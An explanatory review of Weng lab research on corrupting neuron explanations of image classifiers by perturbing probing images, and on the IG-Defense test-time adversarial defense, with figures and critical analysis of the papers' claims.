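# Attacks on neuron explanations and interpretability-guided defenses from Lily Weng's lab

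## How neurons are labeled and how image classifiers are attacked

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bus" or "bedroom". It computes the scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the numbers inside these neurons, and nobody decides what each one should respond to. Some researchers try to describe in words what individual neurons respond to. Others study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. Lily Weng's Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab at the University of California San Diego works on both. Since 2023, its members have asked whether an attacker can manipulate the explanations of neurons and whether those explanations can help a model resist attack.

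For most of its history, Weng's lab studied robustness and interpretability separately. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024), a one-page summary for a conference talk, lists them as separate areas. The robustness work goes back to 2017 and consists largely of ways to measure or prove how much change a network can withstand. The interpretability work consists of tools for describing neurons and for building networks that base their predictions on named concepts. The summary mentions the robustness of neuron explanations only in its closing lines. A later project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, includes both subjects in its title, which refers to interpretable networks "with Robustness Guarantees". UC San Diego's article on the award, *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, is mostly about interpretability.

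### Labeling a neuron

In this work, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer. The layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces one channel, a coarse grid of numbers called the activation map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers pass a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation map for every image. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) pointed out that, after this recording, the main labeling methods of the time go through the same three steps.

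1. Set an activation threshold. Collect all the values in the neuron's activation maps and choose a threshold T that only a small fraction of them exceeds.
2. Mark the active regions. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image by interpolation, and mark every pixel where the value reaches T.
3. Choose the most similar concept. Score each candidate concept against the marked regions with a similarity function, and give the neuron the concept with the highest score.

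The first two steps use only the network and the probing images, and the methods differ only in the third. A label therefore depends on the probing images as well as the network, so someone who alters the images may change the label without changing the network. The 2023 attack on neuron labels exploits this dependence.

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*, relies on a probing dataset named Broden in which human annotators have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. The concepts range from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. The threshold lets through the top 0.5 percent of activation values. The similarity function is intersection over union (IoU), added up over the dataset:

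IoU = (pixels both active and marked with the concept) / (pixels active, marked with the concept, or both)

Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 10,000 pixels, the regions marked "bus" cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 10,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is 0.20. If "truck" covers 6,000 pixels and overlaps the active regions in 1,000, its IoU is 1,000/15,000, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector of a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04, so both concepts pass, and the neuron is labeled "bus" because that concept has the higher IoU. Even this low cutoff can be hard to reach, because the active regions make up only about half a percent of all pixels by construction. A concept that filled 10 percent of the dataset could not have an IoU much above 0.05 even if every active pixel fell on it.

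To evaluate these labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most strongly activated each neuron of AlexNet, an early image network, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons with a recognizable meaning in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of Network Dissection's labels and 91 percent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent. To test whether single neurons are the right thing to label, the researchers mixed the 256 neurons of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer. They then found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, which shows that the original neurons line up with human concepts better than arbitrary combinations of them do. Network Dissection can find only concepts that are in the Broden dataset.

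MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022), removes that limit by writing free text. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the active regions E, and searches for a description d that maximizes log p(d | E) − log p(d). The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these regions with d. The second measures how likely a person would be to use d regardless of the neuron, so subtracting it penalizes vague phrases. Two models estimate these terms after training on about 60,000 descriptions that paid annotators wrote for some 20,000 neurons. On networks absent from the training data, MILAN agreed with human descriptions more closely than Network Dissection did, but it could also be badly wrong, as when it described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

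*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), the lab's own method, labels neurons without marked pixels or human descriptions of neurons. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can score how well any text fits any image. CLIP scores every probing image against every word on a list, by default 20,000 common English words. The method also averages the neuron's activation map into a single number per image, instead of thresholding the map and marking regions. It then labels the neuron with the word that best fits the images on which the neuron is most active. Averaging discards where in the image the neuron was active, so the method can tell a bus from the road under it only through images that show one without the other.

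Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the last layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the correct label is therefore known. In a network trained to recognize scenes, it gave exactly the right class name to 58 percent of 267 neurons, compared with 44 percent for Network Dissection. Neurons in hidden layers have no known correct labels, so the researchers judged 500 randomly chosen ones by eye. They found the description a good match for 65.5 percent, which leaves about a third with doubtful labels even without an attack.

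### Attacking a classifier

Training a network involves computing, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker can run the same computation on an image's pixels and change them in the direction that raises the loss. To keep the change invisible or nearly so, the attacker limits how much any pixel value may change to a perturbation bound, ε. The common setting ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 3 percent of the range.

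The standard method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image. Then the step repeats. In the hardest test of this kind that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker took 20 steps of 2 levels each within a bound of 8.

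Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. In place of the ordinary training images, the network learns from the worst versions of them that the attack can find. Formally, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, over the training data, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ of size at most ε.

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way classified 87.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 45.8 percent under the 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2 percent on unaltered images, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by about eight points. Later models do better than these 2017 figures, but gaining robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

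Adversarial training also takes more computing time, because every update requires running an attack. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) say that one strong variant takes 150 to 200 times as much computing time as standard training. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training would account for roughly an eightfold increase per pass over the data, so the rest of the increase must come from something else. The extra computing time is a reason to look for defenses that don't change training.

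Attackers can target a classifier's explanations as well as its predictions. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision about one image. They searched for a change to the image within ε that moved the map as far as possible without changing the predicted class. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, and another shifts the map toward a chosen part of the image. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the maps changed drastically while the predictions stayed the same. Unlike a saliency map, a neuron label summarizes behavior over a whole probing dataset, so it was not obvious that slight changes to images would change it too.

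### Judging a defense

A defense's measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack may lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that researchers often tested their defenses with attacks that were too weak or badly tuned, and they proposed AutoAttack as a minimum standard. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and maximize different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points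 lower. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47 to 44 percent.

Much of the overestimation comes from gradient masking, in which the defense hides or spoils the gradients that an attack needs, while the misleading images still exist. One model in the survey kept 89 percent accuracy against the first form of gradient descent and 0 percent against the second. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and traced the apparent strength of seven to this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They warned that something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with access, or if a much larger ε brings no more success. If a defense has no usable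 gradient, the attacker can compute one from a smooth approximation of the defense, and if the defense is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

Test-time defenses protect a trained classifier, called the base model, while it is in use, either by cleaning the input or by adapting the model's internals. Researchers can test these defenses with a transfer attack, which computes altered images using the undefended base model and then feeds them to the defended one. An adaptive attack is a more demanding test because its designer knows the defense and tailors the attack to it.

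*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine such defenses, all of which run an iterative computation for every image they classify. Five of them were built on base models that were already robust. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| What the defense does at test time | Reported by its designers | Re-tested | Base model alone |
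|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer defined by a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Shifts the image to raise confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shifts the image to lower an attack detector's score | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Shifts the image to lower a self-supervised loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

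None of the five defenses improved on its base model, and four did worse. Several of these tests used only 1,000 images, so a two-point gap is a difference of 20 images. The evidence that the defenses failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm, except for the detector-based defense, which lost more than five points. The remaining four defenses started from base models with almost no robustness and reached between 3.7 and 33.7 percent, less than adversarial training achieves by itself. Classification took 2 to 518 times as long as with the base model.

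The re-tests also revealed a problem with transfer attacks. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it runs on. If that base model is robust, most of the images passed to the defense are therefore unaltered. The defense in the table's first row scored 60.9 percent on images transferred this way, but 52.2 percent when Croce and colleagues also transferred the altered images from failed attempts.

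Croce and colleagues still thought test-time defenses were worth pursuing, and advised anyone who proposes one to design an adaptive attack against it. Kulkarni and Weng cite this advice as their guide for testing their 2024 defense, which uses neuron importance to decide which activations to keep.

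## 2023: Changing neuron labels by altering the probing images

Srivastava and colleagues presented an attack on neuron labels at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023. They motivated it with a scenario in which an auditor wants to know whether a company's image classifier is biased by skin color. The auditor runs a labeling method on the classifier and looks for neurons that respond to particular skin colors. Auditors can't collect suitable images for every task, so this one asks the company for probing images and checks them for signs of tampering. A company with a biased model has a reason to supply images with changes too slight to see, chosen so that the labels look harmless. An outsider could do the same by altering the images while they travel over a network.

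The attacker must be able to compute gradients through the network and must control some of the probing images, but does not need to know which similarity function the labeling method uses. Because the attack leaves the network unchanged, an auditor who finds unaltered images of the same kind will get the original labels back. Altering the network instead would avoid this problem. Many of the experiments altered Broden, a public dataset, so an auditor could detect the changes by comparing the files with the published ones. The attack is more plausible with specialized images, such as medical scans, of which the auditor has no other copy.

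Brown and Kvinge (2021) had already attacked explanations through example images in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They targeted a method that uses a few dozen pictures to define a concept and then estimates how much that concept matters to a class. After they altered pictures of stripes by at most 8/255, stripes seemed not to matter for recognizing zebras. Changes computed on one network also worked on two networks of other designs, so an attacker may not always need the gradients of the network under audit. Srivastava and colleagues did not report testing this kind of transfer for neuron labels.

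### How the attack works

Ideally, the attacker would search for the smallest change to the images that gives the neuron a different label. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because labels change abruptly: a pixel either reaches the activation threshold or doesn't, and a concept either has the highest score or doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues therefore work with a smoother quantity, the neuron's average activation over the pixels that show a concept c:

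A_c(x) = Σₖ a(x)ₖ · L_c(x)ₖ / Σₖ L_c(x)ₖ

Here a(x)ₖ is the value of the neuron's enlarged activation map at pixel k of image x. L_c(x)ₖ is 1 if the pixel shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. For each image, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes

A_current(x + δ) − A_target(x + δ), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

"Current" is the concept the neuron's label names now, and "target" is the one the attacker wants it to name. If these are "bus" and "bed", the first term lowers the neuron's activation on buses and the second raises it on beds. Few images contain both objects, so most can serve at most one of these aims. The attacker finds δ by projected gradient descent, using this difference instead of the classifier's loss.

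The activation threshold depends on the probing images, which helps the attacker. If the attack weakens the neuron's response to one concept, such as buses, the threshold tends to fall. Regions that were just below it then become active, which can raise the scores of other concepts.

An attacker who only wants to remove the current label can run an untargeted attack, which picks a target at random and counts any new label as a success. A simpler version drops the second term and only lowers activation on the current concept. In the last convolutional layer of the network VGG16, at ε = 4/255, Srivastava and colleagues changed 54 percent of labels with the simpler version and 96 percent with the full one. But the percentages for the simpler version are consistent with a sample of only 13 neurons, so the size of the difference between the two versions is uncertain.

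The objective requires knowing which pixels show each concept. Broden includes this information, but MILAN doesn't use it, and a company that sells neuron labeling as an online service might keep it private. The attacker can then substitute the results of a first run on unaltered images, which gives every neuron a label and a set of active regions. The active regions of a neuron labeled "bus" stand in for the pixels that show buses, and those of a neuron labeled "bed" stand in for the pixels that show beds. With this substitute, the attacker can choose only among labels that some neuron in the network already has.

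### From "bus" to "bed"

The main example is unit 191 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained to recognize scenes. On unaltered Broden images, Network Dissection labels this neuron "bus", with an overlap (IoU) of 0.15. Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 of the 63,296 images, or 4 percent. With ε = 2/255, the label was still "bus", but the overlap dropped to 0.10. With ε = 3/255, the label became "bed", with an overlap of 0.17. Because the false label had a higher overlap than the original, an auditor who treats overlap as a measure of reliability would trust "bed" more than "bus".

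For MILAN, they altered 800 of 36,500 images from the validation set of Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The description of the same neuron changed from "Buses" to "Bed frame" at 2/255 and to "Beds" at 3/255.

Developers normally measure accuracy on a validation set, so a drop in accuracy might reveal the tampering. Srivastava and colleagues found that the network's accuracy fell by less than 2 percent, and concluded that the attack would be hard to detect. But 800 images are only 2.2 percent of the set, so accuracy could not have fallen by more than 2.2 points even if the network had misclassified all of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak test for tampering with so few images. An auditor might learn more from the accuracy on each class, since the changes are concentrated in images of particular things.

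### Label changes without an attacker

Labels can also change by accident. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to the probing images and labeled the neurons again. The table shows the share of neurons in VGG16's last convolutional layer whose labels changed when every image had noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a standard deviation of about 5 of the 255 brightness levels.

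| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

In their abstract, Srivastava and colleagues write that noise of 0.02 can change the concepts of up to 28 percent of neurons in the deeper layers. That figure is for MILAN, while the figure for Network Dissection is about 6 percent. The two methods are hard to compare because the researchers had to decide when two of MILAN's descriptions differ. MILAN itself may also be less stable. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) points to MILAN's relatively small training set as a possible cause of inconsistent descriptions.

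Earlier layers were less sensitive. Noise of 0.05 changed about 6 percent of Network Dissection's labels in the fourth block of VGG16 and less than 1 percent in the third.

Switching to a different set of ordinary photographs can change neuron labels more than adding noise does. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons of a scene classifier, using two of the collections that make up Broden. The two runs gave very different labels to 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labeled "pool-table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. An auditor who gets a different label from new images therefore can't conclude that someone has tampered with the images.

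Noise and the choice of images do not explain the attack's success, though. The most disruptive noise Srivastava and colleagues tried was Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values. Applied to every image at levels of 0.02 and 0.03, it changed 12.5 and 21.7 percent of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer. The designed attack at ε = 6/255, or about 0.024, changed 96 percent while altering fewer than a tenth of the images.

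### How many labels the attack changes

Srivastava and colleagues ran the attack on VGG16 and ResNet50. ResNet50 is a deeper network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the attack on Network Dissection succeeded, using Broden's own region labels. It lists each network's layers from early to late.

| Layer | Any new label: 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Chosen label: 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
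|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, conv1_2 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| VGG16, conv2_2 | 4 | 22 | 39 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| VGG16, conv3_3 | 35 | 58 | 67 | 5 | 14 | 26 |
| VGG16, conv4_3 | 57 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 47 |
| VGG16, conv5_3 | 71 | 96 | 96 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| ResNet50, layer1 | 16 | 76 | 88 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| ResNet50, layer2 | 29 | 85 | 92 | 2 | 20 | 43 |
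| ResNet50, layer3 | 75 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 28 | 46 |
| ResNet50, layer4 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 3 | 23 | 32 |

The abstract claims that the attack can manipulate more than 80 percent of neurons. This holds for the later layers of both networks at 4/255, if any new label counts. Giving a neuron a label the attacker chooses is much harder. Srivastava and colleagues write that this works for more than 50 percent of neurons in higher layers at 6/255, but the rate exceeds 50 percent only in VGG16's last convolutional layer. For the company in the auditing scenario, though, any harmless label might be enough.

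The attack percentages probably come from samples of neurons. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, and the noise results fit counts out of 512, but the attack results for that layer fit 36, 49, 4, 25 and 29 out of 51. If these 51 neurons are a random sample, the true rate for any new label at 6/255 is likely between 87 and 99 percent, so that result is secure. The rate for a chosen label is only a rough estimate, likely between 43 and 70 percent on the same assumption.

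A more important limit is that the attack targets one neuron at a time. The success rate of "more than 80 percent of neurons" comes from separate attacks, each with its own altered images, not from a single altered dataset. An auditor would label the whole network with one dataset, and Srivastava and colleagues did not report what happens to the other neurons when the images are tuned to one of them. Changing the label of unit 191 required altering 4 percent of Broden, so at that rate, attacks on 25 neurons with no images in common would alter the entire dataset. The attacks could share images, but their changes might then conflict. It is therefore far easier for a company to hide two or three telltale neurons than to relabel a layer.

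An earlier experiment suggests how altering all the images would affect neuron labels. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) altered Broden images to make a classifier's predictions wrong, then ran Network Dissection on them. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG16, the share of neurons that matched an object fell from 34.6 to 6.4 percent. This result weakens Srivastava and colleagues' claim to be the first to study how sensitive neuron explanations are, although Dong and colleagues did not try to produce particular labels. It also shows that changes aimed at predictions can disturb a whole layer, but an auditor might be suspicious of a network with so few recognizable neurons. In later work on language models, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas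 and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on single features separately from attacks on many features at once.

The attack is much weaker without Broden's region labels. In the appendix, the highest rate of changed labels that Srivastava and colleagues report with substitute regions is 46 percent, at 6/255 in VGG16's last convolutional layer. Their main text cites that appendix but says the rate is above 60 percent in the higher layers. In the same VGG16 layer, the rate is 23 percent at 4/255, compared with 96 percent when the attacker has the region labels, and 5 percent at 2/255, compared with 71 percent. In the layer before it, the rate with substitute regions is only 14 percent at 6/255. These results suggest that keeping the region labels private would stop most of these attacks, and nearly all of them at the smallest ε, although Srivastava and colleagues conclude that hiding the similarity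 function from users is not a viable defense.

The attack's success also depends on the type of concept. On VGG16, the untargeted attack changed every label that named an object, a part of an object, a scene or a material, but labels for textures and colors were more resistant. This may be because changing brightness by a few levels can disturb the fine patterns that distinguish a bus from a truck but can't turn red into blue. This resistance complicates the auditing scenario, which is about neurons that respond to skin color. Srivastava and colleagues did not test the attack on such neurons, but if the labels for these neurons behave like other color labels, they may be among the hardest to change.

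### Counting changes in MILAN's descriptions

Changes to Network Dissection's labels are easy to see. MILAN's descriptions are free text, so Srivastava and colleagues compared them using the F1-BERT score, an automatic measure of text similarity that equals 1.0 for identical texts. They judged 500 pairs of descriptions by hand and chose a cutoff of 0.642, at which false alarms are as frequent as missed changes. Any pair that scores at or below the cutoff counts as changed.

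Some of their examples show how rough the cutoff is. A change from "doors" to "wall" scores 0.858 and doesn't count, while changes from "blue areas in pictures" to "blue skies" (0.552) and from "plants" to "green grass" (0.49) do. Errors in both directions may cancel out in a total, but a single result near the cutoff is weak evidence. The average scores are a safer measure, and they fell to between 0.41 and 0.44 in the last layer of ResNet50 under the untargeted attack. Some of the new descriptions are unrelated to the old ones, as when one neuron's changed from "birds" to "human faces".

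Targeted attacks on MILAN succeeded on at most 40 percent of neurons in VGG16. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the number of altered images, which the attacker has to guess. If the attacker alters too many, the changes start to affect the neuron's response to unrelated concepts. They report that unit 191's description no longer resembles "beds" once more than 400 images are altered. This is hard to reconcile with their main example, in which they altered 800 images to give the same neuron the description "Beds".

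Srivastava and colleagues say their formulation applies to all neuron explanation methods, but they tested only these two. They did not attack the lab's own CLIP-Dissect, which may well be vulnerable because it relies on average activations, and the attack is good at changing those. But it might also be harder to attack, because it uses no marked regions and CLIP would score the same altered images. Its labels can change even without an attack. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one neuron is labeled "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" depending on how many probing images the method uses.

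### Adversarial training as a partial protection

If small changes to an image affected a neuron less, they would also affect its label less. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on a ResNet50 adversarially trained with changes of up to 2/255. They ran the untargeted attack on Network Dissection's labels for neurons in the third of the model's four layer groups.

| ε of the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
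|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| 4/255 | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| 6/255 | 98.6% | 88.0% |

They concluded that adversarial training helps only a little and that a stronger defense is needed. But the network was trained only on changes of up to 2/255, smaller than those in the larger attacks, and at that size the success rate fell by almost half. Training with a larger ε might protect labels better while further reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The test covers one network and one group of layers, so it doesn't show how much protection to expect elsewhere.

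The protection may come partly from a change in what the neurons respond to. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 30 neurons labeled with colors, compared with 2 in the other, and fewer labeled with objects, scenes and parts. Since color labels resist the attack, a network with more of them should lose fewer labels, even if its object neurons are just as easy to manipulate.

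A shift toward color and texture neurons only partly explains the results of Dong and colleagues on ImageNet networks. Their version of adversarial training also penalized differences between a network's internal responses to an image and to its altered copy. It raised the share of texture neurons in a VGG16 from 11.9 to 18.0 percent but left color neurons at 0.2 percent, and object neurons declined only from 34.6 to 30.9 percent. On altered images, 17.4 percent of this network's neurons still matched an object, compared with 6.4 percent after ordinary training. The object neurons themselves had therefore become more stable.

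## 2024: Using neuron importance to defend a classifier

Kulkarni and Weng presented their test-time defense at ECCV 2024, a computer vision conference. The defense grew out of an analysis of which neurons change when an altered image fools a classifier. For five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, they identified the neurons that matter most to each class and compared the average activations before and after 50 steps of projected gradient descent.

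Averaged over the five models, successful attacks lowered activation by 33 percent in neurons important to the true class and raised it by 33 percent in neurons important to the wrongly predicted class. Activation hardly changed on average in neurons important to other classes or to none. The shifts varied widely between models, with the fall ranging from 18 to 63 percent.

In failed attacks, the activations of the true class's neurons fell even more, by 48 percent on average, so a drop in these activations doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The clearer sign of success is a rise in the activations of one wrong class's neurons. Kulkarni and Weng write that failed attacks lower the activations of all neurons, but in two of their five models, failed attacks raised the activations of the other classes' important neurons. The rise was 5 percent in a model trained with a method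 called DAJAT and 13 percent in one trained with a method called TRADES-AWP.

Some of this shift is expected. After its last convolutional layer, a standard ResNet only averages each channel and computes every class score as a weighted sum of the averages. To lift "dog" above "cat", an attack has to raise activations that count toward "dog" or lower those that count toward "cat". The analysis still suggests where a defender could intervene. Kulkarni and Weng reasoned that a model would resist attacks better if something kept activation from moving to the wrong class's neurons. Their method, IG-Defense (for "interpretability-guided"), suppresses every neuron in the layer except those important to the class the image seems to show.

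### Ranking the neurons

The defense needs an importance ranking for each class, which the developer computes once per base model. Kulkarni and Weng propose two ways to get it.

Leave-one-out ranking switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the score of a class drops:

importance of neuron j to class c = average of [ f_c(x) − f_c(x with neuron j off) ] over probing images x of class c

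Here f_c is the score the model gives to class c. For a layer of 512 neurons, this took about 28 minutes on one graphics card. For the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, a single pass over the images should give the same ranking, because the class scores are weighted sums and switching off a neuron removes exactly its weight times its average activation.

The other ranking adapts CLIP-Dissect, the lab's labeling method, by replacing its list of concept words with the class names. A neuron ranks high for "dog" if it is most active on the images that CLIP matches most closely with the word "dog". Computing this ranking took about 2 minutes. It doesn't account for how the classifier uses a neuron's response, so a neuron could rank high for "dog" while adding little to the "dog" score.

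Neither ranking uses neuron labels such as "bus" or "bed", and leave-one-out ranking uses no words. Leave-one-out performs about as well as the CLIP-based ranking on CIFAR-10 and better on the other datasets, so the defense doesn't seem to depend on describing neurons in terms people understand.

Both rankings need a probing dataset, and Kulkarni and Weng used the training images. A tenth of these images was enough to improve robustness. Kulkarni and Weng did not test the effect of tampering with the probing images, as in the 2023 attack on neuron labels. A developer who ranks neurons with private training data is less exposed to such tampering than an auditor who has to accept images from the company under audit.

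### Guessing the class and predicting again

A developer can't know the correct class of a new image in advance, so IG-Defense runs the network twice. The first run predicts a class, and the second uses that class's neurons to make the final prediction.

1. Store the ranking as a table m with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. An entry is 1 if the neuron is among the k most important for the class, and 0 otherwise.
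2. Add random noise v to the image and run the base model f on the result. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1: ŷ = softmax( f(x + v) / τ ).
3. Run the original image through the network as far as the chosen layer, multiply each neuron's activations A(x) by its entry in mŷ, and let the remaining layers h finish: prediction = h( mŷ · A(x) ).

The temperature τ is set to 0.01, so a class with even a narrow lead gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and on the noisy copy "cat" scores 6.05 and "dog" 6.00. Their weights would be 0.51 and 0.49 without the temperature, but are 0.993 and 0.007 with it.

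| Neuron | In top 2 for "cat" | In top 2 for "dog" | Activation | Weight (mŷ) | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.993 | 3.97 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.993 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

If each class score is the sum of the class's two neurons, the network without a mask gives "dog" 6.1 and "cat" 6.0, so it misclassifies this picture of a cat. After masking, "cat" has 5.96 and "dog" 0.04. But if the first run had guessed "dog", the mask would have removed the cat neurons, and the network would still have answered "dog".

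The defense adds noise because it depends on this guess. An attacker can use the base model to compute an altered image that the model misclassifies. Without noise, the first run is identical to running the base model, so its guess is wrong too. Noise can move an image near the border between two classes back to the correct side. Kulkarni and Weng call this randomized smoothing, though the term usually refers to averaging over many noisy copies. They use one copy by default, with noise whose standard deviation is half the attacker's ε. More noise led to larger gains in robustness but larger losses in accuracy on unaltered images.

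The defense masks neurons in the last convolutional layer, because masking earlier layers sharply reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it keeps 50 of the layer's 512 or 640 neurons for each class. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, most neurons can be kept for a single class. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, each neuron in a layer of 512 is kept for about ten classes on average. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the defense keeps 750 of 2,048 neurons for each class, so the average neuron is kept for about 366 classes and the mask is much less selective.

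### Gains under nine attacks

Kulkarni and Weng measured worst-case robust accuracy with nine attacks, counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. Three attacks target the defended model: a search that uses only the predicted class, a form of projected gradient descent that averages the gradient over 20 runs to cancel out the noise, and AutoAttack. The other six are transfer attacks computed on the base model. Four of these always return an altered image, even when it failed to fool the base model, which avoids the weakness that Croce and colleagues found in ordinary AutoAttack transfers.

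The table gives the average gain over the base model in percentage points, at ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Base models | Ranking | AutoAttack accuracy | Worst-case robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | Leave-one-out | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | CLIP-based | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | Leave-one-out | +4.9 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | CLIP-based | +2.6 | +1.1 |
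| ImageNet | 2 | Leave-one-out | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet | 2 | CLIP-based | +1.4 | +0.6 |

The gains of 2.6, 4.9 and 2.8 points in Kulkarni and Weng's abstract are for AutoAttack with the leave-one-out ranking. The worst-case gains are between a third and three fifths as large. They tested 5,000 images on ImageNet, so a gain of 0.6 points there is about 30 images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it fell by 1.5 points with the CLIP-based ranking and did not fall with leave-one-out.

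Kulkarni and Weng also ran the nine attacks on three of the defenses that Croce and colleagues had re-tested. HD shifts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes, SODEF passes features through a layer defined by a differential equation, and CAAA shifts the image to raise confidence in the first prediction. On three CIFAR-10 base models, these defenses changed worst-case accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.50 points, while IG-Defense added 0.89 to 1.76 points. A single test can be very misleading. With CAAA, the DAJAT model had an accuracy of 75.5 percent under AutoAttack but a worst-case accuracy of 52.45 percent, exactly the same as without the defense.

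IG-Defense runs the network twice, so it takes about twice as long as the base model. SODEF also takes about twice as long, CAAA eight times as long and HD 46 times. The claim that IG-Defense is four times faster is relative to CAAA, which Kulkarni and Weng regard as the strongest earlier defense.

### What the noise and the mask contribute

Kulkarni and Weng tested which parts of the defense matter by removing them one at a time from the version built on the TRADES-AWP model, a wide variant of ResNet. The table shows accuracy in percent.

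| Version | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| Noise, no mask | 84.93 | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| Noise, 50 random neurons kept per class | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| CLIP-based mask, no noise | 85.09 | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| CLIP-based mask and noise | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |
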